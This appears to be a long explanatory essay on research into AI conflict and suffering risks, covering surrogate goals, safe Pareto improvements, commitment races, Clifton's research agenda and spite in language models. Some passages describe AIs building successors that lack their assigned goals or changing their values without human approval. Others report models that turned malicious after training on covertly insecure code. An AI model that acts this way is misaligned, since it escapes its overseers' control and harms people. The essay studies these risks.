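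Whether the remedy is worth the risk depends on how bad a failed singleton would be compared with continued competition. Let *C* be the suffering expected from competition, *B* the suffering under a singleton with bad goals, and *p* the chance that its goals are good, in which case there is no suffering. The singleton is better if (1 − *p*)*B* is less than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than 1 − *C*/*B*. If a bad singleton would be ten times as bad as competition, the chance of good goals must be above 90 per cent. If it would be twice as bad, the chance must be above 50 per cent, and if it would be no worse, even a small chance is enough.

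Nobody knows these numbers, and Sotala told the Future of Life Institute that it was impossible to give real probabilities for s-risks. An indifferent singleton might be less harmful than a divided world because it would have no rivals on Earth to fight or threaten. But it would also have no compassionate rivals to bargain with, and a near miss could be far worse than either an indifferent singleton or a divided world. Fail-safe measures would help, because a fallback that reduced *B* from ten times *C* to twice *C* would lower the threshold from 90 to 50 per cent.

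Hanson considered the gamble unnecessary. He feared that a single global system might decay, destroy itself or prevent expansion into space, and thought that competition was the only robust protection against decay and self-destruction. Not everyone at FRI would share his fear about expansion, since Tomasik expected it to increase suffering. But a decaying global system could still cause a great deal of suffering before it collapsed.

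A central authority could also enforce only a few prohibitions and leave everything else to competition. Gloor's report shows why some prohibitions would be needed. If a superintelligence gave every living person a galaxy and imposed no rules, some would use theirs for torture. But enforcing even one rule against torture would mean inspecting every computer in every galaxy, and a power capable of that could enforce any other rule.

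## Threats to cause suffering, and surrogate goals as a defence

In a world without a central authority, an AI that cares about suffering is vulnerable to threats that wouldn't work on an indifferent one. Suppose an indifferent rival could run a million suffering minds using 1 unit of resources, and the caring AI would give up 100 units to prevent this. The rival can threaten to run them unless it gets 40 units, and the threat has a good chance of working. The caring AI can't make the same threat in return, because its rival doesn't care about suffering.

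Sotala and Gloor wrote in 2017 that a superintelligence in conflict with someone who cares about suffering might blackmail them by creating large numbers of suffering minds, or threatening to. They treated this as a separate route to vast suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's revised text of the 2016 article by Althaus and Gloor mentions such extortion only in passing.

A threat causes suffering only if the target refuses to pay and the threatener carries it out. Doing so gains the threatener nothing at that point, but it may follow through to make its later threats believable, or because it has already programmed its systems to do so. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a post on how AIs that can read each other's code might bargain, even very capable AIs may fail to settle because they start from different assumptions and so make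 incompatible demands. For example, one AI may have resolved never to pay when the other has resolved always to carry out its threats.

Like Matt in Daniel's story, the threatener need not be a sadist. Matt's victim, Greta, can end her ordeal by complying, but when a rival extorts a compassionate AI, the victims are bystanders who have nothing to offer and may have been created only as leverage. The threat is more effective if the AI cares more about them.

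This is why Sotala and Gloor thought that reducing suffering was a risky fallback goal for an AI in a multipolar world. An AI that had fallen back on this goal would care only about reducing suffering, so any rival that knew this could threaten to cause suffering.

### Yudkowsky's separation from the worst designs

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which he last edited on 5 December 2017, Yudkowsky proposed keeping AGI designs far from any that could produce a fate worse than death. He imagined an AGI that contains an exact description, *V*, of everything people value. A single sign error would make it pursue −*V*, the worst world people can imagine. The description would also reveal the most effective threat against the AGI, to bring about that same world.

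An obvious fix is to add a second term, *W*, to the AGI's goal, making it *U* = *V* + *W*. *W* makes the AGI treat something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular long number on it, as the worst possible outcome. An AGI with a reversed sign would then fill the universe with such pieces of paper, and an extortionist would threaten to write down the number.

Yudkowsky thought the patch would fail because the AGI would realise that nobody would write the number if the AGI didn't disvalue it so strongly, and would leave *W* out of its successor's goals. He considered choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, which would give the AGI a reason to keep *W*. The designers would then have to weight *W* so that the AGI spent only a little effort on preventing the event.

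He preferred never to give an early AGI a full description of human values. It would do limited tasks and have only the kinds of effects that its operators had approved. People labelling examples for it would mark both death and anything worse as "bad". A rival would then gain nothing by threatening the AGI with torture instead of death, because it would treat the two alike. Sotala and Gloor recommended research on this idea partly because it might prevent extortion.

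One drawback of the proposal is that an AGI that can't distinguish death from something worse won't take extra care to avoid the worse outcome. A rival could also still threaten the AGI's owners, who know what they fear. Developers have done the opposite of what was proposed, training today's leading models on huge amounts of human writing, which describes the worst things that can happen to people in great detail.

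### Alice and the platinum sphere

Researchers at FRI had independently thought of something like Yudkowsky's patch and were more hopeful about it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post. The post appeared on Baumann's website that December and on FRI's blog in February 2018 (Center on Long-Term Risk, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, 2018).

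Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can therefore demand money and threaten to kill her if she refuses. To protect herself, Alice changes her goals in advance so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob learns of this and threatens to make the sphere instead.

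Alice takes the new threat as seriously as the old one, so she may well pay. If she refuses and Bob follows through, the result is a harmless ball of metal, and Alice is still alive. The surrogate goal makes failed extortion less harmful but does not prevent extortion.

Baumann doubted that people could change their goals in this way, though he wondered whether anger at the burning of flags or holy books works a little like a surrogate goal. He had AI systems in mind. An AI that controls valuable assets and has learned what people want might face threats to kill people, and its designers could give it a surrogate goal from the start.

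An example with invented numbers shows how much a surrogate goal could reduce a target's expected loss. In nine cases out of ten, the target gives in to a threat and loses 40. In the tenth, it refuses, the threatener follows through, and the target loses 100. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46. With a surrogate goal that works perfectly, the target loses nothing by its original standards in the tenth case, and the expected loss falls to 36.

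| Situation | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | 46 |
| The surrogate goal deflects every threat | 36 |
| It deflects only half of them | 41 |
| It deflects all of them, but attracts 30 per cent more threats | 46.8 |
| It deflects all of them, but the price of peace rises from 40 to 52 | 46.8 |

The last two rows show that a surrogate goal leaves the target worse off if it makes the target even moderately easier to exploit. Someone who cares mainly about preventing extreme suffering might still accept the surrogate goal, because in both rows the target loses only resources.

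### What a surrogate goal needs

Bob must find the sphere just as good a target as Alice's life. Baumann called a surrogate goal with this property threatener-neutral. His own example probably lacks it, because a sphere of that size would contain about 880 kilograms of platinum, worth tens of millions of dollars, and a robber with a gun could threaten Alice's life much more convincingly. The difficulty of carrying out a threat also changes over time and differs between threateners. Baumann therefore suggested choosing a surrogate that is about as easy to threaten as the original goal, or even a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each situation.

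Baumann wanted the surrogate goal to make threats neither more nor less profitable. If it made them more profitable, Bob would threaten Alice more often. If it made them less profitable, he might punish her for considering it, and he would aim the punishment at what she really cares about. Baumann thought measures that hurt threateners, such as a firm commitment never to give in, might still be useful, but that Alice should adopt the surrogate goal first so that it would deflect any punishment for them.

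The new goal must also be separate from the old one. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate, a death threat would target both goals. Even if her surrogate were preventing the sphere, Bob might threaten both to make it and to kill her. Baumann's remedy was to make Alice's horror grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob could strengthen his threat by proposing a bigger sphere rather than adding a death threat.

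The surrogate goal should not affect Alice's behaviour in ordinary life, because platinum spheres of exactly that size hardly ever occur. Alternatively, she could care about spheres only when someone makes one as part of a threat. An AI with a goal like this would have to distinguish threats reliably from trade, which is hard. A shopkeeper who withholds goods until the customer pays also sets a condition, but isn't making a threat.

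Bob must also believe that Alice has changed. If he thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life as before, which leaves her no worse off than without the surrogate goal. Once she has changed, she has a reason to hide it, because Bob can't use the sphere in a threat if he doesn't know about it. She would do better to announce the change before making it. With AI systems, the threatener might be able to check whether the target has changed by running an accurate simulation of it.

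Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to build successors without it. The agent might also adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first. Baumann replied that Alice could make herself value keeping her new goals, though he admitted that banning all changes could block useful ones. An agent that chose its whole policy in advance would not need a new goal, because it could resolve to treat threats about spheres as seriously as threats to its life, and stick to that.

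Ordinary safety rules may stop an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers a rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. But a misaligned AI could abuse this exception, which would weaken a rule meant to keep values fixed.

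### Hidden costs and many targets

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann counted private information as one of two main obstacles, because neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) then modelled a threatener who alone knows how much it would lose by following through, including from damage to its reputation and the reactions of third parties. A companion paper, *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019), modelled the separate problem of two sides who are unsure about each other but know how unsure they both are.

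No single surrogate goal is neutral for every threatener. Suppose that half of all possible threateners would have to spend 10 units more to make the sphere than to kill Alice, and the other half 10 units less. If Alice fears the two equally, the first half will still threaten her life. She could deflect them by fearing the sphere so much that they could demand more than 10 extra units for not making it. But the other half could demand the extra units too, so they would gain more from extortion than before.

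Surrogate goals are also harder to use if many agents adopt them. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them hates a different object, Bob may go back to threatening her life to reach them all at once. If everyone hates the same object, Alice may have to give in to threats meant for strangers. Baumann thought that people with similar original goals should have similar surrogates. He had no solution for coordinating this, and noted that some agents would gain by choosing a surrogate that few others shared.

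Baumann also suggested a bolder version, in which Alice adopts the surrogate goal of preventing something she originally wanted. If Bob then carried out his threat, he would bring about what she originally wanted. Baumann called this version particularly brittle. Unless the new goal stays dormant until someone makes a threat, Alice will spend her time preventing what she used to want.

### Safe Pareto improvements

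A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Rivals often can't tell whether a settlement would be a Pareto improvement, because they disagree about what would happen without it. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists, for example, would each accept 60 points only if neither side thought it had more than a 60 per cent chance of winning everything.

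In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) looked for changes that don't depend on such forecasts. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how the parties bargain that is certain to leave each of them at least as well off as the original bargaining would have, however that would have gone. Surrogate goals are a special case.

In the main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert with oil under it, and each parliament leaves the decision to a representative. A representative can demand the desert or give it up, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

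The parliaments could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other gives the same one. The representatives' choice and its stakes are the same as before, so they should choose the same way. If one would have given way, that one still will. If both would have insisted, they still will, but there will be no war because neither has brought an army.

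Oesterheld and Conitzer needed to assume that representatives ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption holds only if the representatives mind the harmless clash as much as a war. A representative who privately thought nobody would get hurt would insist more often, and the other country would lose by agreeing to the arrangement. The same conflict may also have several SPIs, in which case the parties have to bargain over which one to use.

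*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who act through computer programs that can respond to each other's code. The programs first work out what they would have done by default. If the result would be wasteful, they switch to one that is better for both players. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs that fail to agree simulate a war and accept its outcome instead of fighting. The simulation would have to exclude sentient soldiers, or it might itself cause the suffering that Tomasik feared.

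Making failure less harmful may tempt each side to demand more, as insurance can make people careless. The Center proposes that an AI should make the same demands whether or not its opponent has agreed to the SPI. According to the Center, the 2024 paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose the same SPI out of self-interest and would end up no worse off than if it had given in completely. But the players must commit simultaneously and be able to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, and real AI systems may not meet these conditions.

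Other work broadens the idea. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider, such as a friend of both players, who must decide which game they should play without knowing how they will play it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, have the players choose between symbols that mean nothing in themselves. The players agree beforehand which real actions and payments will follow from each combination. One example is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player hopes the other will swerve:

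| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

No payoff falls, and most rise. Every difference between payoffs is half as large, so the incentives keep their proportions. If the other player dares, swerving is now better than daring by 5 instead of 10, and if the other swerves, daring is better by 1 instead of 2. The players therefore have no reason to dare more often than before. They can't make the collision harmless, because that would change the proportions. When both choose the symbol for daring, they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that both really dare and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, for an average payoff of −2.

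The same paper proposes selling the risk to an outsider. With only the original payoffs in the table, any outcome except a collision gives the players 6 in total, and a collision gives them −18. The players agree never to collide in reality. If both choose the symbol for daring, they pay the outsider 24, which leaves each of them with the usual −9. If each dares one time in six, both dare once in 36 games on average, so the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5⅓ to 6. The outsider must have no influence over how they play, and the players must not be able to raise the price by promising to be reckless.

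Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often such methods work on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Combining symbols with payments between the players produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But payments also made it harder for the players to agree on one SPI, because each would prefer the version that paid it more. Real conflicts aren't random games, so the experiment is better evidence about which method is stronger than about how many wars any of them could prevent.

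### Tests with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that David, a restaurant owner, buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

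A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to the threat of burning money exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary threat. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which means further training, on examples of the desired answers
- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat and then answers the translation
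- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation

The three steps take place in separate conversations. The model is given only the translated threat when it decides whether to give in, so it can't discount the threat on the grounds that nobody would really get hurt.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step procedure close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour there by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, and fine-tuning by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 per cent when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 per cent when they didn't. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests, but not GPT-4's, apparently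 because Claude 3 Opus refused more questions.

The researchers had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before testing. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. These models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

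The experiment tested only the target's side. No second AI had to choose between ruining David's reputation and burning its own money, or decide whether to believe in David's surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues also made the models treat the two threats equally, which gives a threatener no reason to prefer the harmless one. They suggest that an agent could give in slightly less often to ordinary threats, at the risk of a worse outcome if the threatener ignores the surrogate. Their scenarios allowed only giving in or refusing. A real restaurant owner could also counter the rumours with advertisements, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

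## From the essays to a research programme on conflict between AI systems

Surrogate goals are one of many proposals in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that Jesse Clifton published in January 2020, two months before FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Clifton wanted to prevent "cooperation failures" among powerful AI systems, meaning wars, coercion, arms races and other outcomes that needlessly waste what the parties could have had.

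Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It does not have to be AGI. If two governments entered a disastrous war on the advice of narrow but powerful AI tools, Clifton would count that as a cooperation failure too.

### What Clifton asked

Economists and political scientists had studied cooperation for decades, but Clifton thought AI would change the problem. AI systems may become much better than people at making credible commitments, altering themselves or building successors, and predicting each other. These abilities could help or harm. For example, a country that can't convince its rival that it will honour a treaty might deploy an AI that is unable to break it, but it might also deploy one that is unable to back down.

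After an introduction, the agenda has six parts, and most of them overlap with something FRI's authors had already written:

| Part | A typical question | Earlier FRI work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | Is one dominant AI power safer than several? | Tomasik's 2014 essay on AI, Daniel's talk |
| Credibility | When can one AI believe another's promise or threat? | Tomasik raised the problem but left it to others |
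| Peaceful bargaining | Which settlements would rational rivals prefer to fighting? | Tomasik on compromise, Baumann on surrogate goals |
| Current AI methods | Will AIs that train together learn to punish unfairness at their own expense? | Very little |
| Humans in the loop | How do people bargain with machines? | Very little |
| Rational agency | Should an agent treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do? | Oesterheld on cooperation between similar agents |

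Clifton cites Baumann and Oesterheld. Tomasik's influence is harder to trace, though he and Clifton both drew on Fearon's work on war and Nash's work on bargaining. Clifton also asked whether a failed AI is more likely to miss human values narrowly or by a wide margin, a question that had worried Gloor in 2016.

Some of the new questions are practical. Clifton suggested studying ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets to find out what threateners gain, who else gets hurt and which targets are most vulnerable. He wasn't sure how much of this would apply to AI systems, but thought it might be useful where people still make the decisions.

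### From peace among nations to the design of AI

Tomasik wanted donors to promote tolerance, treaties and stronger international institutions because he thought friendlier nations would build AGI more carefully. Clifton focused more on interactions between powerful AI systems, asking why even very capable ones might fail to reach agreements and what their designers could do about it. Good relations between countries don't guarantee agreement between their AIs, because friendly governments could still deploy systems that lock themselves into incompatible demands. It is also possible for AIs deployed by hostile governments to settle reliably.

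The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions*, an older ranked list, gives 10 out of 10 to the question of how much suffering controlled and uncontrolled AI would cause, the same score Tomasik gave it in 2014. The page is now marked as out of date and directs readers to Clifton's agenda. In a later post about its work on multi-agent systems, the Center ranked several s-risks in which agents deliberately cause suffering among the largest in expectation. It considered designing more cooperative AI systems one of the most promising ways to reduce them. Tomasik's 2014 figures for future suffering had left out war.

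Clifton also considered governments. He thought a single dominant AI power looked safer at first sight, because once dominant it would have nobody to fight. But scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest, and helping one side to dominate might speed up the race. He therefore called for a more detailed comparison before anyone tried to promote either one dominant power or several.

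Working on design has a practical advantage because a few companies train the leading models, and a change in their methods could affect a great many negotiations. But no company or government wants its own AI to be the softer negotiator. This is partly why DiGiovanni favours safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. The main kinds of SPI make a failed negotiation less destructive without changing what either side demands, so neither has to give up bargaining power.

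### The race to commit first

Clifton used the game of Chicken to explain one way in which capable agents might ruin each other. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. He gave the game these payoffs, with the first driver's listed first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver keeps going | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

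A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The other driver then does best to swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. Since whoever commits first wins, both drivers want to commit as early as possible, but if they throw out their wheels at the same moment, both lose 10.

An AI could do the same by building a successor that will carry out a threat unless it gets what it demands. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out that their demands total 120 per cent.

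Suppose each agent is 95 per cent sure that the other hasn't committed yet and won't do so in time. Committing is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45, and swerving is worth 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05. Both therefore commit, each wrongly expecting that the other won't. With these payoffs, an agent should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 10 per cent likely to commit too.

Agents with accurate beliefs would do much better. In one equilibrium, each commits with a probability of 10 per cent, so they collide once in a hundred encounters. If the loss from a collision were 1,000 instead of 10, each would commit only once in a thousand encounters, and they would collide once in a million. Making collisions worse would therefore reduce the average damage, because the agents would be so much more careful. The danger comes mostly from agents that are overconfident about being first,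 or that commit before considering what their rival might be doing.

Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*, although he later noted that people had been thinking about it since 2009. He thought it could affect any agent that chooses its actions by their expected consequences. In a note added to the post in September 2020, he called it one of the most important things to think about. Careful agents are at a particular disadvantage, because a more reckless rival may commit while they are still thinking.

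Better monitoring can make simultaneous commitments less likely, because a country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device while there is still time to react. But it can also encourage commitments, since a country has little reason to commit itself unless its rival can see that it has done so. Clifton wanted to know when each effect is stronger, and he suggested looking at existing schemes such as the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members let each other fly over their territory to observe military activity.

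### Commitments that leave room for a deal

Clifton suggested a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat of disaster only if the rival refuses a particular split of the prize, rather than whenever it is denied the whole prize. In the equilibrium with random commitments, each agent's expected payoff is −0.1, so both would be better off with almost any split of a prize worth 1.

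The two agents must still agree on what split is fair. In Tomasik's example, the deep ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning and the animal welfarists 20 per cent. Nash's rule gives the welfarists about 33 points and the ecologists about 89. Another rule on Clifton's list, which gives both sides equal gains over fighting, produces about 31 and 91. If the welfarists commit to refusing anything below 33 and the ecologists to refusing anything below 90, no settlement satisfies both, and a difference of one or two points triggers both threats. Clifton admitted that his mechanism was brittle in this way and suggested committing to a longer bargaining procedure instead of a single offer.

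Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) don't require agents to agree about what is fair. If the players in Clifton's game of Chicken used the renegotiating programs from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, an agent that would have lost 10 in a collision would lose at most 1, the same as if it had swerved. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee a better outcome than this.

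Clifton took a simpler example of programs that read each other from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a different one. Clifton pointed out that reading the other program may not be enough. If two robots act by pressing buttons, each also has to know that the program it read controls the other robot's finger.

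People have similar trouble when they can't rely on each other's promises. Clifton cites a 2017 experiment in which war game participants went to war much more often when they could not enforce commitments.

### Wouldn't capable AIs avoid a costly war?

Critics of this research expect AI systems clever enough to fight a catastrophic war to be able to avoid it. Fighting wastes resources that the two sides could have divided, so both sides have a strong reason to seek a settlement, and they might be far better at finding one than any human researcher.

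Clifton answered this objection in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022). He called a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved. He disputed both of the objection's premises, that AGIs will avoid conflicts that are costly to themselves and that conflicts that are costly to people are also costly to AGIs.

The commitment race supports his doubts about the first claim, because an agent can be extremely intelligent and still have to act before it knows what its rival has done. Private information causes a separate problem. Clifton's agenda describes a 2011 model by Fey and Ramsay, in which rivals who don't know each other's strength can be sure of peace only if fighting would cause large enough losses. Suppose each of two states is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the state itself knows which. A strong state has a 90 per cent chance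 of beating a weak one and a 50 per cent chance of beating a strong one, so its overall chance of winning is 0.7. Either state might be strong, so a settlement that both are sure to accept must give each of them at least 0.7 minus its losses from fighting. The two shares fit into a total of 1 only if those losses are at least 0.2 for each side.

More intelligence does not change that calculation. In a contest for the whole future, the losses from fighting might be far less than a fifth of the prize. AIs might avoid the problem by proving their strength to each other, which is one reason Clifton was so interested in transparency. But a strong AI might lose its advantage by revealing how it would fight.

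Spiteful AIs are the clearest exception to the second claim. A spiteful agent is willing to accept a loss to make its rival lose. In the example based on Fearon's work, two evenly matched states each lose 0.1 by fighting over a territory worth 1, and both prefer peace if the first gets between 0.4 and 0.6. If each state also dislikes the other's gains half as much as it likes its own, the range shrinks to between about 0.47 and 0.53. If each dislikes them just as much as it likes its own, the only split both would accept is an equal one, which is no better for either than war. Neither state would then regret going to war, even though people caught in the middle could lose everything.

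DiGiovanni concedes to the critics that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely, because early AIs or the people supervising them might make crude commitments that their wiser successors can't undo. It is also unclear whether general progress in AI will produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

This is a reasonable answer, but it greatly narrows the case for the research. If AIs have a 95 per cent chance of finding peaceful methods without help, CLR's work can matter only in the other 5 per cent, and only if somebody acts on it before the bad commitments are made. With stakes this large, that could still justify a small research group. The research might also backfire. Clifton warned that a better understanding of commitment could make threats more effective, and that naive uses of game theory may have done more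 harm than good in the Cold War.

### Spite and malice in language models

Clifton's agenda called for experiments with existing AI systems as well as theory. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024) proposed identifying the properties that make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict and testing current systems for them. CLR has since replaced that agenda but has kept working on one such property, spite.

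The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes unpublished experiments on whether models become spiteful after training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. There is good reason to suspect that they might. If two players always share 10 points, a model that maximises its own points behaves identically to one that minimises its opponent's, so the training rewards both equally. Their behaviour differs only in other games. Given a choice between 6 points for each player and 5 for itself with 1 for its opponent, the first model would choose 6 points each, and the second would choose the option that leaves its opponent with 1.

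The Center on Long-Term Risk's published experiments deal with malice more generally. The best known, listed on its *Research* page, is a collaboration between Jan Betley, who led it, and researchers from several groups. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and other models to write code with security holes without telling the user. When they asked the models about unrelated subjects, some answers contained malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. As many as half of the answers were misaligned in this way. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it seems to depend on the apparent deceit rather than the code itself.

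Even harmless material can have a similar effect. In a follow-up experiment, GPT-4.1 learned only to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other matters of style, but then gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on the original study's tests. In 2026, researchers including CLR's Niels Warncke trained models to show one trait and measured how others changed. Models trained to claim sentience often became more power-seeking, and the researchers found no single reliable way to predict such side effects.

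These results make it more believable that a developer could produce a malicious AI by accident. They are only indirect evidence about conflict, because the models were answering questions rather than bargaining, and a model that talks about enslaving humans may not act on it. Among the experiments connected with FRI's early ideas, Oesterheld and colleagues' test of surrogate goals comes much closer to a real threat.

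### CLR's priorities in late 2026

Two agendas now cover most of CLR's research, according to its research page. One aims to prevent malevolent AI, which CLR defines as AI that would deliberately create suffering if it had the opportunity. The other is about SPIs. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, but CLR says his agenda still influences its priorities, especially the work on SPIs.

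The agenda on malevolent AI grew out of broader research on the personalities that language models acquire in training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) announced that the empirical team would concentrate on malevolent personalities. As one concern, CLR's researchers suggest that when several AIs interact during training, a model might reward or punish other copies for behaviour it likes or dislikes, and so influence what the training reinforces.

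DiGiovanni leads the work on SPIs, which CLR reorganised in April 2026 after a workshop with outside researchers. It has three parts:

- testing whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs later, or make clear mistakes when they reason about them
- working out when an agent would choose an SPI out of self-interest, and persuading AI companies not to close off the option
- preparing to hand some of the research over to AI assistants

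The first tests are under way, and *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how to extend them. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and doesn't know how well results from today's models will apply to later ones. He has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs even with a lot of background material, which is some evidence against the view that general ability will solve the problem.

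CLR asks little of AI companies, suggesting, for example, that they include good explanations of SPIs in their training data. In its summer update, it named its own "very limited capacity" as the main obstacle to progress on SPIs, and in August it ran a four-week online course to find more people who could do the work.

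## The essays compared with later accounts of multipolar and structural risk

Between 2019 and 2025, researchers outside FRI described several ways competition could make AI dangerous even if every system did what its owner wanted. FRI's writers had described some of these dangers years earlier. The table sorts their main writings by who competes, when they compete, how many winners remain, and whether the harm depends on a faulty system or malicious intent.

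| Writing | Who competes | Before or after AGI | One winner or many | Does harm need a faulty or ill-meant system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik on disasters, 2013 | Frightened nations | Before | One, unless they agree to share | Partly. Rushed AI may fail, but some values also lose out |
| Tomasik on compromise, 2013 | Movements with different values | Before | One, unless they agree to share | No. The losers lose even if the AI works perfectly |
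| Tomasik on arms races, 2013 | Governments | Before | One | Mostly. A hasty AI fails, or a hostile government uses it |
| Tomasik's estimate for cooperation, 2014 | Two superpowers | Before | One, unless they compromise | No |
| Tomasik on AI and future suffering, 2014 | States, companies and their AIs | Both | Many at first, then probably one | No. An AI that works well may still ignore suffering |
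| Tomasik on simulated battles, September 2013 or later | Powers with advanced AI | After | Several | No. Accurate planning is enough, if simulated soldiers can suffer |
| Althaus and Gloor, 2016 | Two factions, in a single sentence | After | Either | No. Indifference is enough |
| Daniel, 2017 | Agents who want the same resources | After | Many | No |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Firms that run software copies of human brains | After | Many, unless a singleton forms | No for the firms, yes for a superintelligence with flawed goals |
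| Baumann on threats, 2018 | An AI and someone who threatens it | After | Several | Yes. Somebody makes a threat and carries it out |

The essays set before AGI describe a winner-take-all race, and most of the writings in which several powers remain are set after AGI. Only Tomasik's 2014 essay covers the period in between, when companies and governments use many AI systems of similar ability. The later accounts deal mostly with that period.

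### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019 researchers usually divided the dangers of AI into accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road, and misuse, such as a person faking a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division covers only the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to also ask how a technology changes people's incentives, and how those incentives change the technology. They called this a structural perspective.

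Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause it, because interlocking timetables forced each country to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians disagree about how much the railways mattered.

AI could change incentives in a similar way. If it helped a state track its rival's missile submarines, the rival might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. A nuclear war could follow even if no AI system had failed or fired a weapon.

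Incentives can also make AI systems less safe. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars was involved in a fatal crash. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

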